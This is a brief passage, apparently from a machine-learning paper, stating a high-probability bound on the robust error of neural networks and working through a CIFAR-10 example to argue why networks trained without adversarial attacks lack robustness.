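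$$\frac{c_0-2c_1}{dW_0} - \sqrt{\frac{\log(d/\delta)}{N}}$$

with high probability, up to constants and smaller terms, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The largest output of a network of width W₀ is about dW₀. For CIFAR-10's N and d and δ = 0.01, the square root is about 0.016, so the margin c₀ has to exceed 1.6% of that largest output before the theorem guarantees any robust error. It helps to explain why networks trained without attacks lack robustness, but it does not cover adversarial training.
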